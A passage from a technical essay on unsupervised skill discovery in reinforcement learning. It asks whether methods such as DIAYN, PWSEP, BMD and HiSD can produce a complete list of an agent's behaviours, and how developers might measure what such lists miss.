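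The theorem also covers only the worst reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) examines average performance over randomly drawn rewards, for an agent that has to respond to a new reward without further training. When the rewards are white noise, the objective is almost identical to that of VISR, an existing skill discovery method. Mutual information methods may therefore prepare an agent well for typical tasks as well as for the worst one, but that would not make the skills they find a complete list of what the agent can do.

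### Algorithms that recover more corners

Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm for finding every corner. Yang and colleagues proposed three measures, and the last one leads, in theory, to a complete list.

*LSEPIN* checks for duplicate codes. For each code, it measures how much information the state gives about whether the agent is using that code, and takes the lowest value. In the building, two codes on separate corners have an LSEPIN of 0.310 nats. Four codes with two on each corner have the same mutual information, but their LSEPIN is 0.100 nats, both because each code is rarer and because an observer can't distinguish a code from the other one on its corner. Adding LSEPIN to the training objective discourages duplicates, but it doesn't recover corners that lie inside the circle.

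*WSEP* replaces the circle with the sum of the Wasserstein distances between every pair of skills. Wasserstein distance is the least-effort measure behind METRA. Suppose that moving probability between any two places in the building takes the same effort. The west and east policies are then 0.7 apart, and each is 0.4 from the climbing policy. With three skills, using one for each policy gives a total of 1.5, while using two for walking west and one for walking east gives 1.4. WSEP finds the climbing policy because including it gives the higher total.

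With four skills, WSEP again misses one of the three corners. Assigning two skills to walking west and two to walking east scores 2.8, while covering all three corners with one duplicate scores at most 2.6. A developer would have to choose the right number of skills without knowing the number of corners. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that WSEP always selects corners, but show that it can select some corners more than once and miss others.

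*PWSEP* finds the corners one at a time:

1. Learn a skill that is as far as possible from a random starting policy.
2. Consider every possible blend of the skills found so far, and learn a new skill that is as far as possible from the nearest blend.
3. Repeat step 2 until the distance is zero.

In the building, the search might start with walking west. The farthest policy from that is walking east. Every blend of those two spends 10 per cent of its time on the upper floor, and the climbing policy is 0.1 away from the nearest blend, so climbing comes next. After that, every achievable distribution is a blend of known skills, so the distance is zero and the search ends. Yang and colleagues prove that PWSEP finds a new corner in every round until it has found them all. The developer would know from the zero distance that the list is complete, which repeated searches could not establish however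 often they agreed.

In practice, the search for the farthest policy can fail. In a branching maze, PWSEP's last skill moved away from the others instead of going down an unexplored branch. A small distance may therefore mean either that the list is complete or that the learner got stuck. The number of rounds is also a problem, because a world with a million corners needs a million rounds. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents PWSEP as a way to discover the corners.

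An earlier algorithm, SFOLS, finds a complete set of policies when someone has specified the quantities that rewards may depend on. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes how it repeatedly picks the highest-priority weighting of those quantities and learns a policy for it, ending with a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every weighting. Yang and colleagues credit SFOLS as the first algorithm to solve vertex discovery, but point out that it may also learn policies that are not vertices, so its list can be longer than necessary.

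One can also describe the polytope without listing its corners. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, use the fact that the time an agent spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there. This gives a set of linear equations for the share of time spent on each combination of state and action. All the solutions have the form

d = Φw + b,

where Φ and b depend only on the environment, and the numbers in w select a policy. The only other requirement is that no share may be negative. With 10 states and 4 actions, d has 40 entries, however many corners there are.

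If the developer knows the equations exactly, a standard optimisation program can find the most time that any policy could spend on the upper floor. For larger worlds, Agarwal and colleagues learn Φ and b from data, so the answer is only as good as the approximation. This approach could replace the list for a developer who already has a question, but it wouldn't help someone who needs to discover what to ask.

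### Chaining skills into longer behaviour

A list could be much shorter if the developer is allowed to combine its entries. Separate entries for throwing, freezing and walking cover the parts of the XLand agent's ramp trick, but the developer still has to think of combining them or run a planner like the one in DADS.

In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of base policies that is sufficient once the agent can combine them. In the option keyboard, a second policy sets the weight of each quantity in the reward based on the current state. The agent then uses predictions from the base policies to choose the action expected to do best under those weights.

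Their method, OKB, starts with one base policy and trains a second policy to combine the base policies available. It then looks for tasks in which some action would do better than anything the combination can produce. If it finds one, it adds a base policy for that task. They prove that the final set is no larger than the convex coverage set and still allows the best behaviour for every weighting of the given quantities.

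In Minecart, a standard test, OKB scored close to the best possible with only two or three base policies. Combining policies also extended what the agent could do. In a ten-by-ten grid, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other, a task that no fixed weighting of the two types can express. An agent using OKB's base policies learned this order, while an agent that learned the task directly from individual actions failed.

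However, a developer can make a list complete by making its entries trivial. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, an agent with four skills, each of which always repeats a different action, can reproduce all 1,048,576 deterministic policies if it can switch skills at every step. From this list, the developer learns only which actions the agent can take. Anyone who claims that a list is complete under chaining therefore needs to state how often the agent may switch skills and who has to find the right sequence.

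Chaining skills also can't supply an action that none of them uses. In the building, neither the west skill nor the east skill ever uses the climbing action, so any mixture of the two still spends 10 per cent of its time on the upper floor.

### Behaviours that no corner represents

Even a complete set of corners can omit behaviours a developer would want to know about. In the four-by-four room, without noise and with γ close to 1, the agent can go to any cell and stay there, so the polytope has exactly 16 corners, one for each cell. A perfect learner with 16 codes finds all of them, so the list is complete in the sense of vertex discovery.

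However, the list has no entry for walking round the edge of the room. An agent that does this spends a twelfth of its time in each edge cell, which is the average of standing still in each of the twelve. The clockwise and anticlockwise circuits, which DIAYN could not distinguish, are also the same point. A reward that depends only on the current cell can't favour either direction, or favour walking over standing still.

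The obvious remedy is to include more in the state. Suppose it records the previous cell as well as the current one. There are then 64 possible states, and the complete list has 466 corners:

- 16 ways of standing still
- 24 ways of shuttling between two neighbouring cells
- 426 circuits, made up of 213 closed loops in two directions each.

In this room, the exact optimum for a mutual information learner is to find only the first 40 behaviours, which are standing still and shuttling back and forth. Each of these lies ln 40, or 3.69 nats, from their average. The smallest circuits, round four cells, are 3.00 nats from that average, and the circuit round the edge is 1.90 nats away. Longer circuits are closer because they spread the agent's time over more states. A perfect learner therefore gives all 426 circuits a probability of zero. It would learn to stand still even though nothing went wrong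 in training, which is what people usually blame when discussing why DIAYN's robots often learned to hold a pose.

Yang and colleagues make a related point about robots. They say mutual information methods divide up the states and label each part with a code, whereas walking, running and flipping require a particular sequence of states.

Some behaviours are difficult to express with the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no such reward can capture certain sets of acceptable behaviours or certain rankings of trajectories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Under such a reward, if always going left and always going right are both best, then so is any policy that mixes the two.

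The same paper points out that no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. A list of best policies therefore need not include any deliberately random policy. That would be a serious omission if the agent could evade a guard by choosing its route at random. Recording more of the past in the state can fix the problem with directions, but it makes the polytope larger and doesn't fix the problem with randomness.

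The analysis also treats each skill as a policy with its own parameters, whereas real methods use one network for all skills. Eysenbach and colleagues note that such a network may be unable to represent some state distributions, which would leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate regions. The developer's network may then be unable to reach a corner that the body and the building allow.

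## Whose behaviours are on the list, and how to check it

Every corner of the polytope is something some policy could do in the developer's building. But the agent the developer wants to put there has one particular policy, which may be unable to do most of those things. Nearly all the methods described so far train a new policy, so their lists describe that new policy rather than the agent's.

Gregor and colleagues separate the options an agent knows how to use from the theoretical set of all options, but they do not mean to limit the agent to its current abilities. They write that an agent seeking empowerment should aim for states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning. VIC is therefore designed to find what an agent can learn to do, whereas a developer checking a finished agent wants to know what it can already do.

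The body and environment limit both the skills a particular learner picks up with a given amount of training and the behaviours the finished agent can produce. These two sets may overlap, but neither necessarily contains the other. To find out what the finished agent can do, a developer could train a new learner in its place, freeze the agent and learn only what inputs to give it, or split recordings of its runs into skills.

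### Training a fresh learner

Usually, the developer puts an untrained policy into the same body and environment, trains it with a skill discovery reward, and then runs the policy several times with each code to see what it does.

The false entries are skills that the new policy learned but the finished agent never did. They still describe what the body can do, which matters if the agent will keep learning, as the XLand agent did when it picked up the follower task.

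The omissions come from the difference in training. The XLand agent trained for 100,000 times as many steps as CIC and DiMS are allowed for practice without a task in the benchmark used to test them. Even a longer search might not find the slab trick, because a skill discovery method has no goals that would make the trick worth learning.

A compromise would be to start the search from a copy of the finished agent and record how much further training each skill took. An entry might then read "reaches the upper floor after 10,000 more steps", so the developer can see how close the agent is to the behaviour.

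### Freezing the agent and learning its inputs

The closest published example of this design is BMD, a method for robots from *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and turn random noise into actions. Different noise can lead to different actions in the same state. For instance, if the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, the policy can learn both routes.

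Longhini and colleagues wanted to preserve this variety when a policy trains further on a task. BMD therefore begins by searching for the behaviours that the policy already has:

1. Draw a skill code and hold it fixed for the run.
2. At each step, let a small *steering policy* choose the noise, based on the state and the code.
3. Let the frozen policy turn the state and the noise into an action.
4. Have a discriminator guess the code from the resulting state, and give the steering policy DIAYN's reward.
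5. Train the steering policy and the discriminator, leave the frozen policy unchanged, and repeat with gradually longer runs.

The researchers tested the search on policies whose behaviours they already knew. In each demonstration, a point moved from the middle of a flat area to a goal. One set of demonstrations had one goal, another had two and a third had four. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set and searched each policy with four codes. The table compares the estimated mutual information with the maximum possible for each number of goals.

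| Goals in the demonstrations | Estimate (nats) | Maximum (nats) | Count from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 2.9 |

The search listed no extra behaviours for the policy with one goal. For the policy with four goals, the count is too low, although each code produced its own consistent path. This is probably because the discriminator receives states from the whole run, and the four paths are close together near the start.

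This design can produce its own kind of false entry, because the steering policy may supply some of the skill. Suppose a frozen policy steps left when the noise is negative and right when it is positive. With ordinary noise, it wanders and takes 20 steps to the left in a row about once in a million runs. If a steering policy always supplies negative noise, the frozen policy does this every time. The entry "walks 20 steps to the left" then describes the agent and the steering policy together.

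Longhini and colleagues limit this effect by penalising noise that departs from the usual distribution. A developer could also run the agent with ordinary noise and record how often each listed behaviour occurs. The steered behaviour would still matter if an outsider could control the agent's inputs.

The XLand agent receives a goal as one of its inputs, so the steering policy could choose goals instead of noise. There seems to be no published study that does this, so the following is a proposal. It needs three precautions:

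- *Hold the goal fixed for the whole run.* A steering policy that could change it at every step might lead the agent along a route that the agent would never find alone.
- *Vary the layout at random, independently of the code.* The slab trick appears only when there is no ramp, so the search has to include such layouts. But if the code selected the layout, the discriminator could identify the code from the position of the walls while the agent stood still.
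- *Hide the goal from the discriminator.* Otherwise it could identify the code from the goal, whatever the agent did.

Such a search would miss any behaviour that none of the available goals brings out. It could also miss behaviour that depends on others, such as leaving a contested sphere alone, unless the runs included other players.

Other methods examine a fixed agent without using skill codes. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, the user provides a vocabulary of state properties and a simulator. The algorithm interacts with the agent and returns a set of capabilities, with the conditions and effects of each. It works whatever the agent's internal policy, but the tests covered only deterministic games with a fully visible state.

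*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the approach to random outcomes. To test whether a capability makes a property true, the algorithm has the agent use the capability many times from a state where the property is false. The paper proves that the resulting description is complete if the given properties and capability names can express what the agent does. These entries are more informative than a skill code because they include conditions and probabilities. However, if the vocabulary has no term for a slab leaning against the upper floor, the description can't include the step that makes the slab trick work.

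### How further training changes the list

A list describes one version of an agent. In one of Longhini and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had 24 possible routes across a table with obstacles. The original policy succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on 20 of them. The researchers then trained it further using several standard methods that did not try to preserve variety. The number of routes fell to between one and about six, depending on the method. A list made before this training would have included more than a dozen routes that the robot no longer took.

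One of these methods left the original network unchanged and trained only a policy that chose its noise. The robot then took just two routes, but the network could still produce the others if someone changed the noise. Watching this robot would reveal much less than searching the network's noise inputs. Any list based on recordings has the same problem.

### Splitting recorded runs into skills

Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, divide recordings into skills without using actions or rewards. Their method, HiSD, works in four steps:

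1. Turn each video frame into a list of several hundred numbers that describe its appearance.
2. Assign each frame to one of K skills, preferring skills whose typical frames look similar and penalising changes of skill between frames that are close together in time.
3. Replace each unbroken stretch of one skill with a single symbol, so that a run becomes a short sequence such as "wood, workbench, pickaxe".
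4. Look for pairs of symbols that recur, and replace each such pair with a new symbol for a higher-level skill.

They tested HiSD on two games. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the recordings came from a planning program. In Minecraft, they came from VPT, a trained agent from OpenAI, so this test did analyse the behaviour of a fixed agent. The researchers used VPT as a source of imperfect demonstrations and were not trying to audit it. They collected 500 runs in which it obtained two blocks of stone, and stopped each run at that point.

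Harvey and colleagues worked out the correct labels from the game's records of what the agent collected, crafted and broke. They then measured overlap, which is the number of frames that a discovered skill shares with a labelled skill, divided by the number of frames in either. With their 44 detailed labels, the average overlap was 49 per cent when they matched discovered skills to labels separately in each run, and 12 per cent when the same matching had to hold across all runs. With 14 broader categories, the figures were 43 and 33 per cent.

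An inventory needs the matching that holds across runs, because an entry should mean the same thing every time. With 44 skills, HiSD's "skill 7" in one run often had little to do with its "skill 7" in another. HiSD still did better than two earlier methods that also received the agent's actions and the correct order of the skills.

Errors in the labels also carry over into the higher-level skills. With the correct labels, the tree that step 4 built for a run had about 23 parts on average, compared with 283 when it used HiSD's labels for the 44 skills. The step requires exact repetition, so one stray symbol makes two similar sequences count as different. In a Craftax task where the skills always came in the same order, all 500 runs should have shared one tree, but HiSD produced 36.

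This design lists only behaviours the agent has actually performed, because it takes them from recordings. Some may still have been luck, such as a slab that happened to land in the right place. To check, the developer would have to make the agent repeat the behaviour, but a video segment contains no instructions for that. Harvey and colleagues trained new policies to imitate the segments, plus a controller to choose among them. In Minecraft, this system collected a log in half its attempts, while one built from the correct labels always succeeded. For an inventory, imitation brings back the original problem, because the skills are now those of the new policies rather than the original agent.

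The omissions are more serious. If a behaviour never occurs in 500 runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of runs under the same conditions. That limit may not hold under other conditions. For example, if every recorded level had a ramp, the agent had no reason to throw a slab. The VPT recordings also leave out failed runs and everything the agent might do after collecting its second block of stone.

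HiSD's settings also limit the list. Somebody has to choose K, the maximum number of skills, although Harvey and colleagues found that setting it too high does only moderate harm. Each frame can belong to only one skill, so HiSD can't record two things an agent does at once, such as walking while holding an object.

### Language-model agents

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for language-model agents, describes adapting unsupervised skill discovery to these agents as "one possible path" and reports that current systems mostly depend on preset curricula, demonstrations or explicit rewards. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on language models in *UpSkill*. They put a strategy number, which serves as the skill code, in front of each maths problem. For each word or word fragment in the answer, the reward includes the logarithm of the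 ratio between its probability under that number and its average probability under all the numbers. The model is also rewarded for correct answers. With two of the three open-weight models tested, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3 per cent on average, but the third model got worse. The model could earn some of the reward by wording the same solution differently. This is a fresh-learner design, because UpSkill changes the model and the strategies belong to the changed version. The self-written tests that Lu and colleagues used on GPT-4o examine a fixed model, but they don't use skill codes or a discriminator.

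### What the usual scores measure

Even if a list describes the right agent, the developer needs to know how much it leaves out. Researchers usually report discriminator accuracy, coverage, performance on later tasks or agreement between training runs, but none of these directly measures completeness.

Discriminator accuracy shows that the codes lead to different behaviour and that each code is consistent enough to recognise. It doesn't show that the differences matter, and according to *SCALAR* (2026) they are often subtle. Accuracy also depends on the discriminator's capacity, and it can be perfect even when the list covers only two of an agent's hundred behaviours.

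*Coverage* measures how widely the agent travelled, but several skills may cover the same ground. *Automatic Curriculum for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a method that switches between rewards during training. One chose rewards only to increase coverage. The other also aimed for high mutual information and a high LSEPIN, the score of the least distinct skill. In a branching maze, the first version had 6 per cent more coverage, but its LSEPIN was 10 per cent lower. In one example, three of the first version's skills were crowded into the left side of the maze.

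*Performance on later tasks* shows whether the skills are useful for those tasks. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results, in the paper's own units, for a four-legged ant that had to reach certain destinations. Higher is better in every column.

| Training method | Coverage | Mutual information | LSEPIN | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DADS, with its original tuning | 2,501 | 248 | 29.9 | −0.34 |
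| Yang and colleagues' method | 2,271 | 133 | 26.7 | −0.47 |
| DIAYN plus SMM, a bonus for an even spread over states | 2,417 | 123 | 18.2 | −0.68 |
| DIAYN plus APT, a bonus for states far from others | 1,082 | 28 | 2.6 | −0.99 |
| Switching between rewards at random | 308 | 21 | about 0 | −1.00 |
| DIAYN plus ICM, a bonus for surprising outcomes | 627 | 30 | about 0 | −1.00 |

DIAYN with SMM covered almost as much as DADS, but it had half the mutual information and did much worse on the task. LSEPIN correlated most closely with task reward, at 0.99, compared with 0.91 for coverage. These correlations come from only six methods, and the task rewards an ant for getting to different places. A task that required the ant to flip over might have ranked the methods differently. A good score also doesn't show whether the agent lacks skills that the task doesn't need.

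*Agreement between training runs* shows whether a search finds the same behaviours each time. Longhini and colleagues ran BMD three times on a four-legged robot that could walk to four goals. Two runs found all four goals, but no code led to the same goal in both. The third run used two codes for one goal and missed another. A developer comparing lists therefore has to match the behaviours and ignore the code numbers.

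The overlap between two lists gives an estimate, probably too low, of how many behaviours both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If two searches find 20 behaviours each and 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The two lists together contain 24, so only one behaviour would be missing. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent samples and that every behaviour is equally easy to find, but skill discovery runs are all biased towards the same familiar places.

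### Planting behaviours to see how many the search finds

A more direct test is to give an agent behaviours the developer knows about and count how many the search recovers. Longhini and colleagues' policies with one, two and four goals are a small version of this test.

The developer could train a copy of the agent to perform 20 additional behaviours. It has to be a copy because further training can remove old behaviours, as it did with the routes across the table. Then somebody who doesn't know what the 20 behaviours are runs the search. Before the search, the developer needs to decide what counts as recovering a behaviour, for example that one code produces it in at least eight runs out of ten.

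This would also show whether the list describes the right agent. A fresh learner never runs the copy, so it could recover a planted behaviour only by coincidence. A search that freezes the copy and learns which inputs to give it should recover the behaviour much more reliably.

Suppose the search recovers 12 of the 20. The recovery rate is p = 12/20, or 60 per cent, but 20 behaviours are a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

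[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n).

Here n is the number of planted behaviours, and k is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval for the share of such behaviours that the search finds is about 39 to 78 per cent. Recovering 60 out of 100 would narrow it to between 50 and 69 per cent. Even recovering 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84 per cent.

The overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of behaviour. Suppose 12 of the planted behaviours are single movements and eight require several steps, and the search recovers 11 of the single movements but only one of the others. It has recovered 60 per cent overall, but it would be nearly useless for finding something like the slab trick. The developer should therefore plant several behaviours of each kind that matters and report the rates separately.

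The number of codes can also change the result. In another test, Longhini and colleagues moved the four goals and trained the policy further. With four codes, the final policy reached only three of the goals reliably. With eight or 16 codes, one version of their method reached all four, but another version got worse. A recovery rate is valid only for the settings used in the test, so the developer has to use the same settings for the actual search.

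The recovery rate can be used to estimate how many unplanned behaviours are missing only if they are as easy to find as planted ones. On that assumption, if the list contains 30 real behaviours that nobody planted, and the search finds 60 per cent of all behaviours, the agent has about 30/0.6 = 50 unplanned behaviours. Given the interval for the recovery rate, the number could be between 38 and 78. But unplanned behaviours are probably harder to find, because a developer can plant only what somebody has thought of, and direct training tends to make a behaviour frequent and reliable. For example, nobody trained the XLand agent to build a ramp out of a slab, and it did so only when there was no other way up.

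A developer could make the planted behaviours more like this one by training them indirectly. For example, some of the copy's training levels could have an upper floor that it can reach only by moving an object, and the developer could reward it for getting there without demonstrating how. The copy would have to work out its own method, which the developer could record before the search begins. The recovery rate would then apply to behaviours that an agent invents to reach a goal, although the developer would still have chosen the goal.
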